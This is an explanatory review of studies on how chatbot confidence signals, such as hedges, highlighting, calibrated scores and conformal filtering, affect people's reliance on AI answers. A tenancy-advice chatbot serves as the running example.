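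Zhou and colleagues report that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made chatbots seem more competent and led people to rely on them 30% more. Details in the 2024 version of the paper suggest a much smaller effect, since greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.68% in its experiment with 50 people. The 30% was a difference in reliance between participants who had formed different opinions of the friendly chatbot's competence. People who think a chatbot is competent would probably rely on it more with or without a greeting.

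A chatbot's usual level of confidence had a clearer effect. Participants played with one chatbot that was either moderately or very confident, and another that was either moderately confident or unsure. Both chatbots used the same moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". People relied on these phrases about five percentage points more often when the less confident chatbot used them. "Pretty sure" sounds more confident alongside "it could be" than alongside "I'm certain".

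A developer therefore cannot permanently set the meaning of a hedge. If an update made a chatbot more confident about most tenancy questions, users might start to trust answers containing "probably" less, even if those answers were right as often as before.

Participants also relied on moderately confident replies more often for algebra (about 60% of the time) than for law (50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may still think of computers as good at calculation, which is a poor guide to what a language model does well.

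It is doubtful that warmth increases reliance at all. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again. Some assistants added praise and emojis, some explained the issues through the participant's job or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither.

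The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal explanations weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Personal explanations made replies about 21 words longer, so extra length does not always make a chatbot more convincing. The added words were analogies and contained no new arguments.

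None of these changes had a detectable effect on trust or decisions. The experiment had only about 100 people for each assistant, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 1.68% from greetings. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had at first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since the experiment had no comparison group without an assistant. The problem was invented and had no right answer, so we can't tell whether they were wise to change their minds.

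Participants who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent, but they were more likely to follow it.

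## Whether graded confidence signals improve reliance

In most experiments, people follow an AI more readily when it seems sure than when it hedges, but this often doesn't lead them to more right answers. Their accuracy improves only if the AI hedges mainly on its wrong answers, or if they have some way to find a better answer when it hedges.

### A calibrated score that did not raise accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction, then chose between it and the prediction of an AI (a conventional machine-learning model, not a chatbot). Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.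 The researchers had checked that these confidence scores were calibrated.

Without the scores, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With them, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference. The scores therefore brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability, even when participants had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's prediction. But their final accuracy did not improve significantly. (Zhang and colleagues break down their results by the AI's confidence, not by whether it was right.)

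A simple model of reliance helps to explain why. In Liao's talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a right answer is worth R and a wrong one costs L. If the AI is right with probability Pₘ and the person with probability Pₕ, the expected values are

Relying on the AI: PₘR − (1 − Pₘ)L

Relying on oneself: PₕR − (1 − Pₕ)L

Suppose a correct answer gains R and a wrong one loses L, and the AI and the person are right with probabilities Pₘ and Pₕ. The expected payoff from following the AI minus that from relying on one's own judgment is (Pₘ − Pₕ)(R + L), so people should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. A low confidence score is a reason to reject the AI's answer only if the person is more likely to be right.

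In this experiment, confidence signals could not improve the accuracy of participants' decisions. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, and both found the same cases hard. Even where the AI was least confident, participants were on average no more accurate than it was. Where it was very confident, they usually agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to follow it changed few answers.

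Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI, but this lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%. They also had just nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

The tenant guessing at a notice period is in a similar position, since the guess is unlikely to be more accurate than even a doubtful answer from a chatbot. But the tenant can also call an advice line, and Zhang and colleagues' participants had no equivalent.

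### Hedges when people can look things up

In a September 2023 experiment, researchers asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a system now several generations old. Half of those answers were wrong.

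In two of the groups with AI, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
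| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges: unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
| AI with first-person hedges: hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| AI with impersonal hedges: unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges: hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges still helped more with wrong answers than they hurt with right ones, probably because they led people to consult other sources. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. People who check a doubtful answer properly can find out whether it is right, even if the hedge is uninformative.

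Overall accuracy was 64% when the AI never hedged, 73% with first-person hedges, and 68% with impersonal hedges. The result with impersonal hedges was not significantly better than with no hedges. The group without an AI scored 74%, so first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. That is a reasonable reaction to an AI with this record, though a company may not welcome it. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges, including numerical ones such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

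Some people saw no reason to check an answer after the AI hedged. Most of the 186 participants in the two hedging groups thought the hedge meant the AI had trouble with the question. A few thought the system was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice. A tenant who took "I'm not certain" for legal boilerplate would probably ignore it.

The way an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". When the researchers prompted language models of the time to express confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

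### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting can show which part of an answer to check, whereas a hedge at the start applies to everything after it. Researchers tested highlighting with 120 Americans and a search tool built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Participants compared three pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

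The tool usually gave correct measurements for the first two pairs, and all three groups did well on them. On the third pair, its first reply was often wrong, and only 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the group shown red and 58% of the group shown red and green.

The colours worked by getting people to search again. Among participants who saw highlighting and began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 ran a useful second search for the second pair, where the first reply was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so for the third pair. Participants who saw plain text rarely searched again for either pair.

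This is good evidence that people can use an informative signal selectively. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had given the tool correct measurements for everything except the first search on the third pair, so red text often marked a real error that a second search would usually correct. A chatbot trained on the old notice period might show "two months" in red and repeat it when the tenant asked again.

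The researchers also tried schemes with more than two colours and found them less effective. Their results support marking doubtful text more than they support fine gradations.

Highlighting did much less in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, who gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and two photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count. Participants answered first, saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was good or bad. One group saw the advice as it was, and three saw modified versions:

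- a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer
- highlighting on words the model was unsure of
- guidance that did not state the answer directly.

These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making participants less willing to follow any advice, including good advice. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the AI. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, but only on the logic questions. Guidance without a direct answer made people better at sticking to their own right answers in both tasks, but they took much longer. In some cases, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

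The results may differ from those of the car experiment because participants could not check the words they doubted. Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine could not answer, so participants who distrusted part of the advice could only think harder. The highlighting was also hard to interpret, because word probabilities partly reflect phrasing.

Bo and colleagues mention earlier research in which highlighting made AI-written code easier to interpret. Highlighting may work better for code than for the jellybean problem, since a programmer can often run a doubtful line to see whether it works.

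### One score, a diagram or shaded words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared signals that differ in how precisely they show where an answer is uncertain. The participants were 192 Americans who had at least an undergraduate degree and did not work in medicine. They each received eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models now outperform. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search Google before choosing.

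Each participant saw one of four versions of the same answers, with 48 people assigned to each:

- the answer alone
- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- words shaded in darker red the less probable the model had found them, with exact figures when the user pointed at a word.

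| Signal | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accepted overall | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in overall agreement. Acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it offered local reassurance. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the text look safe, as warnings on some headlines can make unmarked headlines more believable. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual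 noise".

The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. Participants followed links for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% when they saw no signal, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to cover "all key information".

The diagram does not appear to have made people careless. Those who saw it accepted no more wrong answers than the group with no signal, and they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the diagram to judge the answer itself instead of checking outside sources. If so, they gave up some checks without any measurable loss of accuracy, but they did not save a significant amount of time. Skipping those checks could reduce accuracy on questions where outside checks work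 better.

The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but shading did not. None of the signals significantly changed final accuracy.

Villavicencio and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions may have hidden some of the benefit. One participant described checking carefully on the web but still got only half the answers right. If people cannot recognise an error even after looking for it, a better signal will not help them much. But difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because participants without an AI in the 2023 hedging experiment got 74% of similar questions right, which shows that searching can work.

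The scores were also unreliable. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test signals like those real chatbots might show, so they did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Such estimates are often too confident about wrong answers. Some participants discounted the AI's certainty because they noticed that it did not match the quality of the answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of accurate scores.

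The three signals also differed in more than how precisely they located doubt. The single score was a percentage the model reported for its answer. The diagram used percentages the model reported for each argument, which the researchers then adjusted, and the shading used word probabilities. The diagram also included arguments against the answer, which might lower people's confidence by themselves. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail needs its own method and display, and that using one method for all three would have been artificial. They also removed obvious conflicts between the scores. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three designs, but it cannot show that precision caused the differences in results.

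### When high confidence goes with wrong answers

An experiment in which the researchers controlled the AI's errors shows more clearly how an overconfident signal affects people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of the puzzles, and could then change their answer. The advice came with a label rating the system's confidence as high, moderate or slight.

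On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had moderate confidence labels.

Misleading confidence labels caused people to rely on the AI both too much and too little. People were more likely to abandon their own right answers for wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence. They were also much more likely to keep their own wrong answers when the AI expressed low confidence in right advice, so underconfidence does harm even when it is meant as caution.

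Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but labels that are always high for right answers and low for wrong ones have perfect discrimination, a much stronger property. The 20-point gain is closer to what an ideal signal could achieve on these puzzles than to what calibration alone would produce. Even with an ideal signal, people who rejected wrong advice still had to solve the puzzle themselves, and participants working alone in an earlier pilot got only about 26% right.

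Every participant also saw a mix of helpful and misleading labels. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels were helpful, hardly better than chance, but participants acted on them anyway. No group worked without labels, so it is unclear whether the mix did more good than harm. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and those with helpful labels may have been easier.

Participants rated highly confident advice more useful than unsure advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but they rated advice with helpful labels only slightly above advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings to choose a confidence signal could easily end up with one that always showed high confidence.

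Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was improved people's decisions. Exaggeration could help in this way when people reject too much good advice. But a chatbot that showed 99% for answers that were 90% likely to be right would also signal to the tenant about to move out that there was no need to check.

### General caution and selective doubt

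In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested the same hedge with good and bad targeting. Their 210 participants in Britain read recorded conversations in which a person told a GPT-4.1-based AI which puzzle pieces to place. The person could not see the AI's board, and the AI had chosen the intended piece only 36% of the time. After each move, participants said whether they would accept it, undo it, give a clearer instruction or ask the AI to explain.

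| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones when they had only the AI's original message. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, while acceptance of right moves fell by a small and statistically insignificant amount. With both the description and the hedges, participants did about as well as those who could see the board.

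The researchers placed those hedges using the correct answers, which a working AI would not have. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged moves were wrong. That is 69%, barely above the 64% expected from hedging at random. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. These hedges seem to have done more harm than good compared with the description alone, although the differences in acceptance were not statistically significant. Participants were also judging recordings, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

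The next table compares how each signal changed acceptance, in percentage points, in this experiment and the two on medical questions. A signal makes reliance more selective if it widens the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones.

| Signal | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on wrong puzzle moves only | −4.9 | −20.7 | +15.8 |
| First-person hedges placed at random | −3.0 | −8.4 | +5.4 |
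| Impersonal hedges placed at random | −11.7 | −15.2 | +3.5 |
| Shaded words | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.3 |
| Diagram of arguments | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| One score for the answer | −6.1 | +3.4 | −9.5 |
| Hedges on puzzle moves where the AI was unsure | −18.5 | −6.9 | −11.6 |

The figures for random hedges compare hedged and unhedged answers within the same group, while those for puzzle hedges compare them with the description alone. Several of the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of their signals altered the gap. Still, the best-targeted signal produced the clearest gain in selectivity. The red measurements in the car experiment fit the same pattern, since they improved choices where the tool was often wrong without noticeably harming the others.

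General caution can pay as well, but only if the AI is wrong often enough. On yes-or-no questions, suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a signal changes acceptance of right answers by r and of wrong answers by w. Final accuracy then changes by

ar − (1 − a)w

For first-person hedges, r is −3.0 points and w is −8.4. Hedging an answer therefore raises accuracy by 2.7 points on average if the AI is right half the time, but lowers it by 1.9 points if the AI is right 90% of the time. First-person hedges start to lower accuracy when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges when it is right more than about 57% of the time. Word shading raises accuracy very little when the AI is right half the time and by nearly 5 points when it is right 90% of the time, although it doesn't make people better at spotting errors.

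These calculations assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, which is uncertain. Still, they are a reason to be careful with experiments in which half the answers are wrong. Researchers choose that proportion to study both kinds of error, but it makes caution look more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is usually right.

Liao concludes that features intended to reduce overreliance often do not work well and sometimes backfire, and describes meta-analysis of this research as still limited. Pooling results across studies will be hard to interpret if it combines signals that track errors with signals that do not. An average effect near zero could mean that confidence signals are useless, or that the harm from signals that do not track errors cancels out the benefit from those that do.

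For now, targeting hedges at wrong answers is the harder part. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the puzzle. Across these models and GPT-4.1, uncertainty predicted a model's own errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones. At those rates, an AI that was right 90% of the time would place more than four in five of its hedges on right answers.

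## Making a signal depend on the question, the setting and the user

A chatbot answers 1,000 questions about tenancies, of which 900 concern common cases, such as an English landlord who wants to sell, and 100 concern rare ones, such as lodgers and students in halls. If every answer carries the label "90%", the label is perfectly calibrated overall but doesn't match the chatbot's accuracy on either the common cases or the rare ones.

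| | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Signal shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 900 | 855 | 95% | 90% |
| Rare cases | 100 | 45 | 45% | 90% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

Suppose checking an answer costs a tenant $20 in lost work for the day, and a wrong answer costs $100. Tenants should then check only answers that are less than 80% likely to be right. If the signal showed 90% for all of 1,000 answers, they would check none, and the 100 errors would cost them $10,000. If it showed 95% for the 900 common cases and 45% for the 100 rare ones, they would check the rare ones, and the total cost would fall to $6,500. The whole saving would go to people with unusual tenancies, for whom the 90% figure is least accurate.

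To avoid this, the signal has to depend on the kind of question.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a confidence signal to be calibrated within each of a list of groups. For every group g and every confidence level p,

P(right | confidence = p and the question is in g) = p

The groups can overlap. A question about a lodger in Scotland with rent arrears falls into three groups, and the signal has to be calibrated for each of them. It does not have to be calibrated for their combination unless the developer lists that as a separate group.

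Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. They give the example of a model that names the capitals of American states and also supplies citations for theorems in advanced mathematics. Its confidence could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall. The basic procedure for correcting this has four steps:

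1. Collect answers that people have marked right or wrong, each with a confidence score from any source.
2. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, measure the gap between the confidence and the share of right answers.
3. Find the combination that contributes most to the total error, taking into account the size of the gap and the number of answers, and move its confidence to the share that were right.
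4. Repeat until all the remaining gaps are small.

The procedure has to repeat because a correction for Scotland can make an earlier correction for lodgers inaccurate. For the 1,000 tenancy answers, it would start with the rare cases, where the gap is 45 points, and then correct the common ones. Together, these corrections would lower the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0675.

To form the groups, Detommaso and colleagues either clustered questions with similar meanings or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether they involved mathematics. They tested four models, all now old, on questions from 16 subjects. Their best multicalibration method reduced the average squared calibration error for law from 0.126 to 0.009. A single adjustment applied to all answers reduced it to 0.010, so most of the improvement did not require groups. Multicalibration beat the single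 adjustment in all 16 subjects, though often narrowly. A single adjustment works well if a model is overconfident about everything, but it would not help the tenancy chatbot, which is sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident.

Small groups are a problem for any method of this kind. With 100 marked answers about rare cases, a developer knows their accuracy to within about 10 percentage points either way, but with ten answers about Scottish lodgers, the margin is about 30 points. The basic procedure can treat chance results in a small group as a pattern, and it left an error of 0.042 for law. The better version pools neighbouring confidence levels, ignores very small groups and stops when its corrections no longer improve results on separate data.

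### Conditions other than the topic

Grouping questions by topic can hide large differences in how reliable the answers are. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After they calibrated its confidence by topic, about 75% of its computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% were right, as expected. But when the model's reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

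That comparison involved fewer than 100 answers, but Fedorova and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale. They had another model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim, and used the replies to form extra groups. On four question sets, adding these groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topic groups alone. The method assumes only that certain features of the text tend to accompany errors, so the written reasoning doesn't have to reflect what happens inside the model. If the tenancy chatbot's reasoning went back and forth between English and Scottish law, its confidence could drop even if the developer hadn't thought to list Scotland as a group.

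A model's calibration can also depend on the language of the question. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, are well calibrated only in English.

The number of right answers to a question can also affect a trust signal. If a tenant asks for one ground on which a landlord can evict someone, a chatbot might say rent arrears the first time and a planned sale the next. Both are right, but a signal that measures agreement between replies would show lower confidence because they differ. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of right answers to a question rose, the models became more accurate but their estimated confidence fell.

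No developer will think of every such condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a program to find the groups. It maps questions so that those on which a model is overconfident lie close together, as do those on which it is underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set they tested, the worst region had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. Hidden miscalibration can therefore affect a large share of users, although the study tested base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

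The developer can use a region on such a map to correct a percentage, but the region has no name, so the developer may be unable to tell the tenant what the correction depends on.

A correction fitted in one setting can also do harm in another. Qwen3-8B got 83% of one set of multiple-choice exam questions right, but only 21% of a set of short factual questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted a topic-based correction to the factual questions and applied it to the exam questions, the Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.233 to 0.432. A correction based on features of the reasoning raised it only to 0.240, and improved on the uncorrected confidence in the other 11 pairings they tried.

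### Cutting an answer until it meets a guarantee

A developer can also choose the percentage in advance and shorten each answer to meet it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that provide guarantees of this kind, to text from language models.

Here is how it could work for a developer who wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claims:

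1. Set aside nine test questions, split the chatbot's answers into separate claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim, for example by how often it reappears when the chatbot answers the question again.
3. For each question, write down the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if there is none.
4. Put the nine scores in order. They might be 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. Take the eighth, 0.70, as the cut-off.
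5. When a tenant asks a new question, delete every claim that scores 0.70 or less.

The new question makes ten. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its own highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. In eight of those ten positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the filter deletes every false claim. With n test questions and a permitted error rate of α, the developer uses the score in position

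k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the cut-off, so the filter deletes more true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto report that their method could guarantee correctness rates of 80% to 90% on factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original text.

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the landlord needs a legal ground (score 0.95), that the notice must be in writing (0.85) and that it must be at least two months (0.60). The filter keeps the first two claims and deletes the third, which is the only one the tenant asked for. The guarantee covers whether the remaining claims are true, but they may not answer the question. It also depends on new questions resembling the test questions and on the test answers still being correct, so it would no longer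 have held after the law changed.

A third weakness is that the guarantee is an average over questions. A filter with a 90% guarantee could leave 95% of answers about common tenancies free of errors but only 45% of those about rare ones, as in the table of 1,000 answers. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the cut-off vary with features of the prompt, so that the guarantee can hold within chosen groups. Varying only the cut-off might leave lodgers with almost nothing to read, because the chatbot makes so many errors about them. The method therefore also lets the promised probability vary with the prompt, which makes the guarantee a graded signal as well as a conditional one. An ordinary tenant might get a full answer with a 90% guarantee, and a lodger a fairly full one with a 60% guarantee.

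### Why "in your case" promises too much

The tenant wants the probability that this answer is right in their own case. Detommaso and colleagues explain why no method can generally supply it. A particular answer may simply be right or wrong, and even where an exact probability makes sense, a program would generally need every possible pair of question and answer to learn it.

Statisticians have proved a similar limit for conformal methods. If almost every question is new and the developer assumes nothing about how questions relate, no method can guarantee 90% for each question while giving informative answers. A developer can get round this limit by assuming, for instance, that a chatbot is about equally reliable on questions with similar wording. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. "How much notice must my landlord give?" has the same wording in Glasgow and in London,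 but tenancy law differs between them, so the chatbot may be more reliable for one city than for the other.

A label that reads "90% likely to be right in your case" is a claim about a group of cases that includes yours, and the percentage can change greatly with the group chosen. For a Glasgow lodger who owes rent, a chatbot might be right about 90% of arrears questions, 60% of Scottish questions and 45% of lodgers' questions, and a company could truthfully print any of the three. An honest label would name its group and test date, as in "In tests in June 2026, 45% of answers about lodgers were right". A narrower group is more relevant to the lodger, but the company has fewer test answers for estimating the chatbot's accuracy on it.

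### Comparing a model with an expert model

All these methods need answers that somebody has marked, which is slow and expensive in specialised fields. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, November 2026) proposes getting some of the information from a stronger model instead.

In this method, a large "expert" model writes reference answers and a smaller "student" model answers the same questions. A program compares the two sets of answers word by word (strictly, token by token) and learns what the student's internal activity looks like when its word matches the expert's word in the same position. After that, the program can estimate from the student's activity alone how typical each word is of what the expert would have written.

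Ermilova and colleagues summarise each answer with 15 indicators. Seven use these estimates, and the other eight are ordinary confidence statistics, such as the average probability of the model's most likely word. A classifier then uses the indicators to predict whether the answer is right. Training it still requires marked answers, though other AI models did the marking in two of the three fields.

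The three fields were short computer programs, mathematics and medicine. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers that the classifier labels as right and the share of wrong answers that it labels as wrong. Guessing scores 50%. In mathematics and medicine, the best combination of all 15 indicators beat the best combination of the eight ordinary ones by less than one percentage point. For the programs, the gain was one to two points in one analysis and 21 points in another.

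The new indicators did not clearly help with transfer between fields and models either. Ermilova and colleagues trained classifiers in seven settings and tested each in all seven, giving 49 pairings. Replacing one ordinary indicator with a new one improved the results in 25 pairings, about as many as expected by chance. Where the results got worse, the loss was small, but relying more heavily on the new indicators generally made transfer worse. Ermilova and colleagues also acknowledge that the method still needs a new calibrator for each new field.

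The word-by-word comparison is crude because it counts different wording as disagreement even when the meaning is the same. More seriously, agreement with an expert model is useful only where that model is right. Ermilova and colleagues treat their expert model as a point of comparison, not as an authority on the truth.

### What the user already knows

Two tenants can see the same percentage and have good reasons to treat it differently, because they know different things. The table divides tenants by whether they doubted the answer when they read it, using an invented signal that is calibrated overall.

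| Chatbot shows | Right when the tenant doubts it | Right when the tenant believes it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 60 of 100 |
| 80% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 |

Among tenants who doubt the chatbot's answer, an answer given with 80% confidence is less likely to be right than one given with 60%. This could happen if the chatbot is most confident about English law and many of the doubters know that they live in Scotland, where the law is different. These tenants would do better to trust the chatbot less when it states higher confidence, but few people would think to do that.

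Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, with some calibrated signals, even a perfectly rational person cannot make the best decisions by trusting confident predictions more than unconfident ones. They call a signal aligned if a prediction is never less likely to be right when the AI or the person is more confident. With an aligned signal, trusting higher numbers more can be the best policy. A developer can align a signal through multicalibration, using people's levels of confidence as the groups. In the example, doubters would see 50% and 40% where believers saw 70% and 90%.

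Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tested the idea on 703 people who played an online card game with advice from an AI. Players tended to do better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Multicalibrating the AI's confidence to the players' confidence improved both the alignment and their results.

A card game has clear odds and players who state their confidence every time. A chatbot, however, would have to ask the tenant for a view before answering. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, asking people to answer first made them accept more wrong predictions.

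### Responding to the user's trust

Trust can also distort how people treat an answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason report that when doctors initially disagreed with an AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

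Srinivasan and Thomason tried changing what the AI displayed according to the user's trust. Doctors diagnosed imaginary patients, and other participants answered school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

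If the last rating was below 5, the AI added reasons why its next answer might be right, and if the rating was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers measured total inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance.

| Change to the display | When | Effect on total inappropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in favour | Trust below 5 | Down by 9% to 38% |
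| Reasons against | Trust above 8 | Down by 19% to 36% |
| Ten-second pause before the final answer | Trust above 8 | Down |
| "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds | Trust below 5 | Little or no improvement |

The 38% is the best result from several experiments, and it applies only to moments of low trust when the person and the AI had disagreed. Each version of each experiment had just 20 or 30 participants. Still, explanations worked better when shown selectively. Showing reasons in favour every time made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because they saw more misleading explanations. The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, where adapting the explanations at moments of low or high trust raised final accuracy from 58% to 68%.

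Outside an experiment, a chatbot would rarely have a measure of how much its user trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from features of the interaction, such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported, and none of the methods reliably detected moments of low or high trust. Even these methods relied on feedback about which of the AI's earlier answers had been right, and a real chatbot seldom gets that feedback.

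High trust is sometimes justified. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, arguing against its own answers whenever a user trusted it would probably cause more errors than it prevented. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's real ability rather than with a fixed threshold.

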